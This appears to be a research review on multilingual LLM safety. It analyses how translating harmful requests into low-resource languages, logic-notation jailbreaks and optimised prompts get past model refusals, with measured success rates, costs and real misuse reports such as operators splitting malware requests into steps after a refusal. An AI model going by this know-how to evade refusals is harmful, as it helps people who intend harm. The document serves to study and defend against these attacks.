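The standard mathematical account of adversarial robustness comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let x be an input, y the right answer, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each input first, by adding some change δ from a permitted set S:

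Adversarial risk = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this minimax problem, the attacker picks the δ that maximises the loss on each input, and the developer picks the θ that minimises the average of those maximum losses. If the adversarial risk is close to zero, almost no permitted change will fool the model.

For images, S usually contains every way of changing each pixel by up to some small amount. For translation, S is a list of languages. Let F(l, x) be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to request x in language l, and 0 otherwise. The adversarial risk is then the any-language rate:

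Any-language rate = average over x of [ max over l of F(l, x) ]

Worst-language rate = max over l of [ average over x of F(l, x) ]

The attacker can choose a new language for each request in the first formula, but must use one language for all requests in the second. Suppose a test has two requests, one that works only in Zulu and one that works only in Hmong. The any-language rate is 100%, but the worst-language rate is 50%.

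The worst case is easier to find among languages than among changes to an image. An image can be altered in too many ways to check them all, so Mądry and colleagues searched for damaging alterations by repeatedly nudging the image in whichever direction raised the loss. Such searches can miss the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than reported. With nine languages and one translation into each, an evaluator can find the exact worst case by sending nine prompts.

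The harder case is "any language that keeps the meaning". A request can be translated into Swahili in many ways, or written in different dialects, scripts or mixtures of languages, and no formula can decide which versions keep the meaning. A test of nine careful translations therefore gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Less careful translations can also work. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe-response rate rose slightly, to 11.15%.

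A model that is robust to one permitted set of changes can also fail completely on another. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Gilmer and colleagues then altered only the background of the images, by larger amounts that left every digit readable to a person, and the classifier got none of the digits right. By the same reasoning, a model that refuses a harmful request however it is worded in English may still answer it when it is asked in Zulu.

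### How much nine languages give an attacker

Deng and colleagues measured both the average rate of unsafe responses across the nine non-English languages they tested and the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one of those languages. For direct requests, these were 5.96% and 27.30% for GPT-4, and 10.19% and 44.76% for ChatGPT.

These any-language rates are lower than one might expect from the averages. Suppose that failures were independent, so that an unsafe answer in Thai made an unsafe answer to the same request in Bengali no more likely. If GPT-4 failed 5.96% of the time in every language, the chance that a request failed in none of the nine would be (1 − 0.0596)^9, or about 58%. The any-language rate would then be:

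1 − (1 − 0.0596)^9 ≈ 42%

For ChatGPT, the same calculation gives 1 − (1 − 0.1019)^9, or about 62%. Both results are minimums, because unequal rates with the same average give a higher total. Using the actual rate in each language raises them to 42.8% and 63.4%.

The table compares the observed rates with three possibilities. With complete overlap, every request that fails in any language also fails in the worst one, so the any-language rate equals the worst-language rate. With no overlap, each request fails in at most one language, so the any-language rate is the sum of the nine individual rates. All figures are percentages.

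| Any-language rate on direct requests | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| If failures overlapped completely | 12.70 | 28.25 |
| Observed | 27.30 | 44.76 |
| If failures were independent | 42.8 | 63.4 |
| If failures never overlapped | 53.65 | 91.75 |

The observed rates are well below those expected if failures in different languages were independent, so the same requests tend to fail in several languages. GPT-4's percentages correspond to 169 unsafe answers across the nine languages. These came from 86 of the 315 requests, or about two languages per failed request. Independent failures would have affected about 135 requests.

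Some requests are probably harder to recognise as harmful in any language, which would produce this pattern. GPT-4 rated all the answers, so excessive strictness about some topic could also contribute by affecting the ratings in all nine languages. Other failures were more specific to a language. ChatGPT was unusually likely to give unsafe answers about weapons in Bengali and about drug abuse in Thai.

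The languages with the most training text overlapped most in which requests drew unsafe answers. In Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, GPT-4 gave 34 unsafe answers on 18 requests. If failures in each language were independent, those answers would have been spread over about 33 requests. In the low-resource languages Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, it gave 96 unsafe answers on 72 requests, compared with about 87 requests under independence. An attacker who had already tried one low-resource language therefore had good reason to try another.

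The results of Yong and colleagues fit this pattern. If failures in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani were independent, the separate rates for each language imply that about 84% of requests would get through in at least one of the four. The observed figure was 79%, so the failures were close to independent.

Correlation limits what an attacker gains from trying more languages, but the gain is still large. GPT-4's any-language rate was more than four times its average and about twice its worst-language rate. Three of the 315 requests got an unsafe answer in English, while 86 got one in at least one of the nine other languages. Deng and colleagues had set the models to answer as consistently as possible, so making each request nine times in English would not have had the same effect.

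Adding the English jailbreak prompt raised the any-language rate to 79.05% for GPT-4 and 99.37% for ChatGPT. (The GPT-4 figure nearly matches the one from Yong and colleagues by coincidence.) GPT-4's rate with the jailbreak prompt in English alone was 28.25%, so an attacker who already had the prompt could still succeed much more often by translating the request.

Few studies report any-language rates for newer models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) gives separate failure rates for direct requests in ten languages, including English. They ranged from 3% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 1.5% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The any-language rate can't be calculated from these figures. For GPT-4o, it could be as low as 8% if the failures overlapped as much as possible, or as high as 50.5% if no request failed in more than one language.

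Talokar and colleagues do report the share of harmful tasks that AI agents complete in at least one language. GPT-5.1 completed between 44% and 53% of the tasks in each of the seven languages, and 77.27% in at least one. If failures in different languages were independent, the combined rate would be about 99%, so the failures overlapped heavily. The tests used multi-turn conversations with up to ten attempts per language, so these rates are not comparable with those for direct requests. Each new language also gave the attacker more attempts, which may explain some of the rise from 53% to 77%.

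### What an attacker still has to do

The any-language rate counts an attack as successful if a judge finds a harmful answer in any language, but a real attacker has to find that answer, read it and get something useful from it.

Machine translation makes the answer cheap to read. Yong and colleagues put the price of Google's translation service at $0.02 per 1,000 characters, so translating a 100-character request into nine languages, and nine 2,000-character answers back into English, would cost about 38 cents.

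Recognising a good answer can be much harder. A fraudster can see whether a phishing email is convincing, but a novice who asks how to make a dangerous chemical may not be able to tell a correct method from a wrong one. The evaluators have a similar problem, because they can check that an answer addresses the request but need expertise to check that it would work.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics problems, then applied jailbreak methods and marked the answers that came back. Their measure is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys, counting only questions that the model answered:

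Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after jailbreak) / original accuracy

One of the methods was translation, tested with Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. On the hardest competition problems, translation cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 40%, from 44.5% to below about 27%. Larger models did not generally lose less accuracy. Some other methods, including retraining the model to undo its refusals, barely reduced accuracy, which is another reason a capable attacker might not choose translation.

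It is unclear how far this applies to harmful requests, since writing a threatening letter is very different from competition mathematics. As a rough illustration, if 40% of GPT-4's unsafe answers had been useless to the attacker, and each successful request had produced only one unsafe answer, the any-language rate of 27.30% would have fallen to a useful rate of about 16%. Successful requests actually got unsafe answers in about two languages on average, so the attacker could sometimes have compared answers.

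### Whether real attackers switch languages

How much this matters depends partly on how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of an undefended image classifier with one that is hardened against attack but less accurate on ordinary images. The hardened classifier is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. A developer would need a similar figure to decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection against language switching.

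There is little public evidence from which to estimate one. AI companies publish reports on the malicious users they catch, and these often mention language, but mainly as a sign of who the users were and whom they wanted to reach. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign against building data centres in the United States. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese, which they published while posing as Americans. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned accounts whose operators wrote prompts in Russian to produce social media comments, mostly in English. The simplest explanation is that these people wrote in the language they knew best.

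In the published cases, malicious users who meet a refusal get around it by means other than changing languages. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who wanted help with malware. After ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, they asked for the code in steps. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the groups that OpenAI caught typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and used other models to carry them out. Changing models may be easier than changing languages, and it avoids the poorer answers that can come with translation.

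Google's reports suggest that the malicious users it detected put little effort into jailbreaks of any kind. In early 2025, its researchers had seen only a "handful" of low-effort attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards with publicly known jailbreak prompts (Computer Weekly), and these attempts failed (TechTarget). A year later, Google (2026) had still not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, skilled and well-resourced hacking teams that often have state backing.

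Google found one large hostile operation involving many languages. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose and copy Gemini's reasoning abilities in languages other than English. Because the aim was to copy the model, this isn't evidence of people using a language to avoid a refusal.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that attackers rarely switch languages. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and their detection systems may work less well in low-resource languages. The reports also concentrate on organised groups, many of which want ordinary-looking text that a model would write in any language. One person who asks for something dangerous in Zulu and gets it is unlikely to appear in these reports. Developers could use their own logs to count how often a user who is refused in one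 language sends the same request in another.

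## When the same prompt could come from an ordinary user or an attacker

Because an ordinary speaker and an attacker can send a model identical words, one might argue that natural distribution shift and adversarial attack are not two kinds of failure at all:

1. The same prompt can come from someone using their own language or from someone who translated it to avoid a refusal.
2. When that happens, the fault in the model is the same.
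3. So the labels describe how people select prompts, and do not name different faults.

The argument mostly holds, though both premises need some qualification.

### Whether the prompts are really identical

Translated prompts often look different from native ones. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) introduces a set of safety tests written in Bengali and cites an earlier finding of a 71% error rate when language models translated prompts into that language. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) lists typical signs of machine translation, such as odd word combinations and simplified grammar. A developer might hope to use these signs to spot attackers.

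Software can detect traces of machine translation with some success. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier recognised machine-translated English text as translated with 90% accuracy. Single sentences are harder to classify. In a German-to-English experiment cited in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2024), a classifier could tell human from machine translation only about 65% of the time. Editing the output by hand may not hide its origin. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that edited machine translation can resemble raw machine output more than unaided human translation does.

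But even a good translation detector would be bad at identifying attackers. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 Bengali prompts are translations sent to avoid a refusal, and that a detector flags 90% of these and 10% of everything else. It would flag 90 evasive prompts and 990 others, so only about one in twelve flagged prompts would be evasive. People also use translation software for innocent reasons, such as writing in a language they speak but never learned to spell. An attacker can avoid any trace of translation by copying a question that a Bengali speaker has posted online.

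Account history is better evidence than the prompt alone, because an attacker and an ordinary user can send identical prompts but are much less likely to have identical account histories. If a user asks in English, gets a refusal and sends the same question in Bengali a minute later, evasion is a likely explanation. But if the user opens a new chat for the Bengali version, the model may receive only the Bengali text, and only the company can connect the two messages. The developer of an open model running on somebody else's computer can't see either message.

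### Whether the fault is the same

A model does the same calculation on the same input, whoever typed it. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two people may get different answers, but the probability of each answer doesn't depend on who is asking. The harm, however, can depend greatly on who receives the answer. Advice on hiding self-injury could lead to a distressed person's death, while a researcher would just record it.

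Ordinary users and attackers might also favour different forms of writing, and models can fail on different forms for different reasons. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open models on 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages. Each prompt came in four forms: plain machine translation, code-switching (mixing two languages in one message), transliteration (writing a language in another script) and "translationese", their term for text machine-translated several times. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of the plain Hindi translations, 48% of the Hindi translationese and 99% of the Hindi prompts transliterated into Latin script.

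Ifebi and colleagues attribute these results to several faults. When a model answers a harmful prompt in plain translation, it has often detected the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal, much as Aziz and colleagues found. In the lowest-resource languages, the harm signal breaks down. They think transliteration destroys the signal in a similar way, and that code-switching confuses the model about which language it is reading. Their published internal measurements are mainly for plain translation, so their explanations for the other forms are more tentative.

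There are two reasons to be cautious about the transliteration results. Qwen's failure rate in Scottish Gaelic fell from 90% to 0% after conversion to Latin letters, which should change little because Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet. The scoring also counted any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, which could include answers to a misunderstood question.

If the explanations are right, a model can have several multilingual faults, each tied to a form of writing. Ordinary users write in these forms too. Someone who always types Hindi in Latin letters can trigger the same fault as someone who chose Latin letters because they get past the model's refusals.

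### What the labels describe

Let F(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt x. Let u(x) be the share of ordinary users' harmful requests that are x, and let a(x) be the same share for attackers.

Unsafe-response rate for ordinary users = Σ u(x) × F(x)

Unsafe-response rate for attackers = Σ a(x) × F(x)

The model's behaviour, F, is the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. A single prompt can have a positive weight in both, so "natural" and "adversarial" make sense only as descriptions of how somebody came to send the prompt, not of the prompt itself.

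The weights u and a also respond differently when the developer improves the model. If the developer fixes the safety failures in Bengali, u hardly changes because Bengali speakers will go on writing in Bengali, but a changes because attackers will switch to whatever still works. This is the main practical difference between the two descriptions, and a test on a fixed list of prompts can't reveal it.

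Researchers often use both labels in the same work. Ifebi and colleagues call their four forms of writing "attack types" but explain the failures by "multilingual distribution shift". These labels are compatible because "attack types" refers to a person choosing the form, while "multilingual distribution shift" refers to the reason the model fails.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, present a new jailbreak method as a study of "natural distribution shifts". They call a shift natural when the prompts look harmless and resemble text from pretraining, and "malicious" when someone has deliberately modified a harmful prompt. They use "natural" to describe the text, much as Taori and colleagues use it for unmodified photographs. But the method generates prompts to make models fail, so it is an attack in the usual sense. They propose broader training data, a standard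 remedy for distribution shift, and it made models more robust to the method but somewhat less useful.

Ren and colleagues list translation into low-resource languages among the existing attacks. A harmful question that a Swahili speaker asks in Swahili has no obvious place in their scheme, because nobody has modified it and it doesn't look harmless.

Other papers classify such prompts differently. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) discusses, under the heading of multilingual attacks, the "unintentional" failures from Deng and colleagues, in which benign users write in their own languages. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes plain harmful requests in translation as "non-adversarial" and reserves "adversarial" for images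 optimised to mislead the model. The same Bengali sentence could therefore count as part of an attack in the first paper and as non-adversarial in the second.

### Five hard cases

If "natural distribution shift" and "adversarial attack" describe how a prompt was selected, the right label depends on whether the person chose the language because of how the model responds to it.

A Bengali speaker who asks a chatbot in Bengali how to hide self-injury is an ordinary user writing in their own language. Many people bring health concerns to chatbots, and *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* cites an OpenAI figure that about 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern health. If the same person had first asked in English, been refused, and then tried Bengali to get around the refusal, the second message would fit the definition of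 an adversarial attack, even though the sender is the person it endangers. Treating them as a hostile user would be cruel, and they need the same response from the model in either language.

The clearest example of an attacker is an English speaker who asks how to build a weapon, is refused, and then translates the question into another language. But calling this person an attacker doesn't change what the model should say. Information that is too dangerous to give them is also too dangerous to give a Bengali speaker who asks in Bengali. The label is more useful for predicting what happens after a refusal, because the English speaker may well try another language, such as Zulu.

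Bilingual users are harder to tell apart from attackers because their everyday writing can look like an attack technique. *Minionese* lists transliteration as an "attack type", but many bilingual people normally type that way. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health charity, mostly from pregnant women, mothers and other carers. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin script. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) likewise treats Latin-script Bengali and mixtures of Bengali and English as practical forms of online writing, which earlier safety tests mostly overlooked.

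The weakness can harm these users even when they ask for nothing harmful. Khullar and colleagues had models sort the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. Qwen3-80B's score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.2 out of 100 on native-script messages and 70.5 on Latin-script ones. When GPT-4o first converted the Latin-script messages into native script, Qwen's score rose to 78.0, so the script seems to have caused most of the gap.

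They also examined why a smaller Qwen model made mistakes on Latin-script messages. In Hindi, the model had understood the message but chosen the wrong category in 73% of its mistakes, while in Telugu, 74% of the mistakes came from failing to understand the message. The same change of script therefore exposed different faults in the two languages, even without an attacker.

Neither this study nor *Minionese* settles how often a model would fail on harmful requests from real bilingual users. This study covers medical sorting, not refusal. *Minionese* mixed languages and converted scripts mechanically, whereas bilingual people switch languages for many reasons and spell Hindi in Latin letters in many ways.

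A user may choose Zulu to make the model fail out of curiosity, with no wish to hurt anyone. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked language models into unwanted answers, including researchers, artists and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. The study describes the activity as "non-malicious" and driven largely by curiosity and fun. But the team recruited people who discussed their results openly, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone with criminal aims.

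Lucas and colleagues count such people as "attackers", their word for any user trying to get an answer that breaks the model's rules. That definition is reasonable for measuring what commonly available tools can achieve, but using it to count people planning harm would exaggerate their number.

The last case is a Bengali speaker who wants to defraud elderly neighbours and asks for a convincing letter in Bengali. This person has never heard of a jailbreak and would have written in Bengali even if the model were strictest in that language. The request is malicious but the choice of language is not adversarial, and the table separates the two.

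| | Chose the language to get past refusal | Wrote as they normally would |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to harm someone else | English speaker translating a weapons question | Bengali speaker planning a fraud |
| Does not | Curious user trying Zulu; person at risk of self-harm who switches after a refusal | Bengali speaker asking about self-harm; bilingual user typing Hindi in Latin script |

A threat model limited to people who translate their requests would leave out the fraudster, and searching the logs for users who switch languages after a refusal would not find them. A developer who adopts the robustness framing also cannot assume that the "real users" in its error rates are innocent. Some harmful requests in any language come from people who intend harm, and a failure in Bengali helps those people just as it endangers someone in distress.

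### Failures of comprehension

Some researchers describe multilingual safety mainly in terms of what a model understands. Malik and colleagues tested three models that accept images and text, using harmful requests in up to 12 languages. Two of them, PALO and Parrot, gained much of their multilingual ability late in training, from largely translated examples. Both models gave unsafe answers to 24–33% of written requests in languages such as English, Spanish and French. PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu.

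Those rates were low because PALO often failed to understand the request and replied with irrelevant or repetitive text or a description of an imaginary picture. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". Refusals were also rare. The third model, Qwen3-VL, had multilingual data at every stage of its training and showed the opposite pattern, with unsafe responses rising from 3% in English to 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali.

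On this account, poor comprehension partly protected PALO from giving unsafe answers, as it did GPT-4 in Hmong. The comparison supports this explanation but can't prove it, since Qwen3-VL differs from the other two models in much more than its languages. The paper probably overstates how actively Qwen3-VL refuses. When the harmful text appeared inside an image, the model refused 4–21% of the time and gave unsafe answers 5–16% of the time, depending on the languages. At least 63% of its responses were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe answers, and some of those may also have been failures to understand.

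Comprehension concerns the shape of F, not the weights, so it can be combined with either label. PALO's poor comprehension of Bengali protects against both a Bengali-speaking fraudster and an English speaker with a translation tool, but it also leaves a Bengali speaker in distress without useful help.

### An inequity between language communities

Lucas and colleagues object that speakers of low-resource languages receive both harmful answers and poor service, which they call a "Dual Curse". They cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in English and 34% of those in Javanese. It also followed ordinary instructions nearly always in English but only about 80% of the time in low-resource languages.

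They argue that safety training creates much of the gap. Before it, Llama 2 gave harmful answers at similar rates in high- and low-resource languages, 77.4% and 80.4%. Afterwards the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, a drop nearly twice as large for high-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that several of their central figures come mainly from this one study and need independent replication.

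Judging inequity means comparing groups, which an overall failure rate doesn't do. If a developer halved GPT-4's failure rate in every language, the model would give far fewer harmful answers, but a request in Javanese would still be 34 times as likely to get one as a request in English. The comparison can also mislead, because a developer could narrow the gap by making the model less safe in English. It is most useful alongside the failure rates themselves.

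The inequity exists whether or not anyone attacks, so it may fit the robustness framing, but Lent (2025) shows in *Beyond Weaponization* that it also matters for security. Much security research uses low-resource languages to break models that mainly serve other people. Lent objects that speakers of those languages may have the most to lose from weak protection, and cites research on attackers who target Amharic speakers, exploiting poor language technology to push harmful content onto vulnerable groups in Ethiopia.

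Lent therefore tested models on attacks within each language. The experiments measured how often slight rewording made small text classifiers mistake the topic of a sentence in 70 languages, 29 of them low-resource. Replacing words with near-synonyms fooled the classifiers much more often than machine-translating the text into Zulu and back. Tests that rely on translation could therefore underestimate what an attacker who knows the language could do. These classifiers don't answer or refuse questions, so the results are only weak evidence of how large the danger is in chatbots.

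Lent shares security researchers' concern with the worst case and argues that a multilingual model is only as secure as its weakest language, but disagrees with earlier work about whom that security is for. Neuwinger and colleagues describe both the risk to users and the risk of attack in one sentence, calling users of low-resource languages "the least protected" and the languages themselves "an easy attack vector".

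### Safety versus security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes a general boundary between the two based on intent. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks. It places natural distribution shift under safety and jailbreaks under security.

The paper's boundary between safety and security clearly classifies two of the five people. The Bengali speaker asking about self-harm is a safety case, and the English speaker with the translated weapons question is a security case. The bilingual user is also a safety case if the message is innocent. The curious user is harder to classify because the paper describes security threats as both intentional and malicious, and this person's behaviour is intentional but not malicious.

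The fraudster is the hardest case to classify as either safety or security. The developer did not intend the harm but the fraudster did, so whether the outcome was "unintended" depends on whose intention counts. The fraudster is malicious and benefits from a weakness in the model, but did not set out to exploit one. Lin and colleagues accept that misuse "often lies at the intersection" of safety and security. That is true here, but it doesn't settle which team at an AI company should handle the case. Intent is a way to classify many users, but not their prompts or the faults those prompts expose.

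Their strongest remaining argument is an analogy from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, so that Bob can tell if interference on the line has changed it. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Interference and an attacker could make the same change to the message, but a defence that works against interference may be useless against an attacker who can adapt to it.

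Safety training in a fixed set of languages can protect the people who write in them, but it may not stop an attacker who switches to another language.

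## Whether ordinary and hostile prompts expose the same weaknesses

If jailbreaks worked best in the languages where ordinary users already get harmful answers, a developer could use one test to find both problems and perhaps one round of training to fix them. Researchers usually use direct requests to approximate ordinary use and jailbreak prompts to approximate attacks, which lets them compare the two on the same models and languages. The approximation is rough because an attacker can also send a direct request in a carefully chosen language.

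### Whether the same languages are weak

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* compares ordinary and hostile prompts most directly. Berk Atil, Rebecca Passonneau and Fred Morstatter sent six models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, in ten languages. They sent each request plainly and in two jailbreak forms. The logic jailbreak restates the request in formal logic notation, and the optimised prompt adds text that earlier researchers had tuned to stop models from refusing. GPT-4o judged which answers were unsafe, and native speakers rated samples in every language except Swahili.

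The optimised prompt made Qwen2.5-14B much less safe in every language, and English went from the model's safest language to its least safe. On direct requests, the model gave unsafe answers 2% of the time in English, 35.5% in Telugu and 39.5% in Swahili. With the optimised prompt, the rates were 99.5% in English, 71% in Telugu and 83% in Swahili.

GPT-4o did not show that reversal. With the same prompt, it gave unsafe answers 15% of the time in English and 82% in Bengali. Bengali was also its weakest language for direct requests, with 8% unsafe answers. Claude Sonnet 4's weakest languages for direct requests were English and Swahili, tied at 6% unsafe answers, but the optimised prompt never worked in English and worked 47.5% of the time in Swahili.

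The table uses the published rates to compare how each model's ten languages rank under direct requests and under each jailbreak. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct requests, lowest to highest language (%) | Correlation with optimised prompt | Correlation with logic jailbreak |
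|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5–47.5 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2–39.5 | −0.81 | −0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6–54 | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4–49.5 | 0.70 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3–8 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5–6 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The three smallest models tended to resist both jailbreaks best in the languages where they were weakest against direct requests. In Llama-3.1-70B, the optimised prompt mostly worked best in languages where the model was already weak, succeeding 23.5% of the time in Spanish and German but 92% in Turkish. The correlations for GPT-4o and Claude mean little, because the difference between 3% and 8% of 200 requests is only ten answers.

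The contrast between the open models also appears on the 520 requests from AdvBench. With the optimised prompt, the correlation there was −0.80 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.74 for Llama-3.1-70B. Atil and colleagues conclude that languages with more training text are safer under direct requests but can be more vulnerable to jailbreaks. That conclusion fits the smaller open models well, but the larger ones less so.

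### Whether low rates reflect failed comprehension

Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow a jailbreak's unusual instructions better in languages they know well. To see how that could reverse the order of languages, it helps to split the unsafe-response rate into two factors:

Unsafe-response rate = share of requests understood × share of understood requests answered harmfully

This assumes that a model can't give a harmful answer to a request it has misunderstood. If a jailbreak almost always prevents refusal, the unsafe-response rate mostly measures how often the model understands the request. Suppose Qwen2.5-14B's rate with the optimised prompt was 71% in Telugu because it understood 71% of the requests, and that it understood the same share of direct requests. Its direct rate of 35.5% would then mean that it answered half of the harmful requests it understood, compared with about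 2% in English. Its safety training would be even weaker in Telugu than the direct rate suggests, and that rate would probably rise if the model's Telugu improved.

Atil and colleagues can't confirm this, because they report unsafe answers but not invalid ones. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, measured harm and the model's comprehension separately. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests with Nigerian settings and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. All were direct requests. Native speakers then scored 120 answers per model and language on both measures. The table gives percentages for three of the six models.

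| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | English | 34 | 13 | 99 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| | Pidgin | 27 | 28 | 87 |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47 | 18 | 50 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 41 | 72 |
| | Pidgin | 37 | 23 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69 | 13 | 98 |
| | Yoruba | 55 | 6 | 92 |
| | Pidgin | 67 | 12 | 98 |

Qwen3-32B understood only 8% of the requests in Yoruba, so its very low harmful rate there is weak evidence of safety. In Pidgin, where it understood most of the requests, its harmful rate was more than twice its English rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash's low harmful rate in Yoruba looks like real protection, because it understood nearly all the requests and refused more than half. GPT-4o mini almost stopped refusing in Yoruba, and its harmful rate more than doubled.

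The comprehension scores also have problems. The raters scored GPT-4o mini as understanding only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused 47%, so the raters may have counted its refusals as failures to understand, though they clearly didn't do that for Gemini. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11% of Yoruba requests but was scored as understanding only 8%, which is impossible under the formula above. The model sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and repeating an insult without understanding it may still count as harmful.

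Even so, the difference between 99% and 8% is too large for the scoring to explain, and an evaluator who recorded only harmful answers would miss it.

### When attack-style prompts widen the gap

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Translation?* that hostile prompts widen the safety gap between English and five Indian languages. If weaker comprehension fully explained the gap, hostile prompts should generally narrow it. Their test set, CompositeHarm, has 140 attack-style prompts from AttaQ, which they describe as using role-play and disguised instructions, and 140 from MM-SafetyBench that describe harmful situations in more ordinary terms. The team machine-translated all 280 into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations.

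Averaged over three models, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.7% in English to 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Marathi and Assamese, and more than 21% in Gujarati and Kannada. Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the three, answered harmfully more than 45% of the time in both Gujarati and Kannada. Shukla and colleagues say that attack-style prompts drove most of the increase, while the rate for contextual prompts rose less steeply. They suggest this is because safety training teaches models to recognise attacks by their English sentence patterns, which translation destroys.

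The evidence for that explanation is thin. The paper gives no table of results by prompt type, and it says the MM-SafetyBench prompts "contributed minimally" to the rates because models mostly gave confused or irrelevant answers to them. MM-SafetyBench was designed for models that accept images, so some of its prompts may make little sense as text alone. If so, the contextual harms transferred "more moderately" partly because some prompts were unclear without their images.

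It is also unclear how much of the increase came from attack-style wording. The paper's example of an evasive answer is a response to a plain Kannada question about phishing, with no role-play or disguise. The model replied with facts about the Kannada language and Karnataka silk. In English, 56.0% of answers were neither refusals nor harmful, about the same as in Gujarati (56.0%) and Kannada (57.5%). Evasive answers therefore don't seem to be peculiar to Indian languages, as Shukla and colleagues suggest.

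Still, a hostile prompt can widen the gap between languages if it is only moderately effective in English. The optimised prompt got unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-14B in English 99.5% of the time, so the rate could not be much higher in any other language. The same prompt worked on GPT-4o in English only 15% of the time, which left plenty of room for a higher rate in Bengali.

Whether a hostile prompt widens the gap between languages also depends on how the gap is measured. When Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak prompt, GPT-4's gap shrank as a ratio but grew from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points. An attacker cares about how many more requests succeed, so the percentage-point gap is more relevant when these failures are treated as a security problem.

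### Separating the causes of a failure

A model can often give unsafe responses in Javanese because it refuses too little in general, because it is weaker in Javanese, or because the test includes a few requests that fail only in Javanese. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct.

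They used MultiJail, the set of 315 prompts in ten languages that Deng and colleagues had published. They tested 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting for how randomly it chooses words. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, which gave about 1.9 million responses. The probability of a safe answer by model j to prompt i in language L is:

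P(safe) = σ( α_i × [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Four of the parameters carry most of the explanation:

- θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- β is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt.
- τ is how much harder this particular prompt is in this particular language, after allowing for the others.

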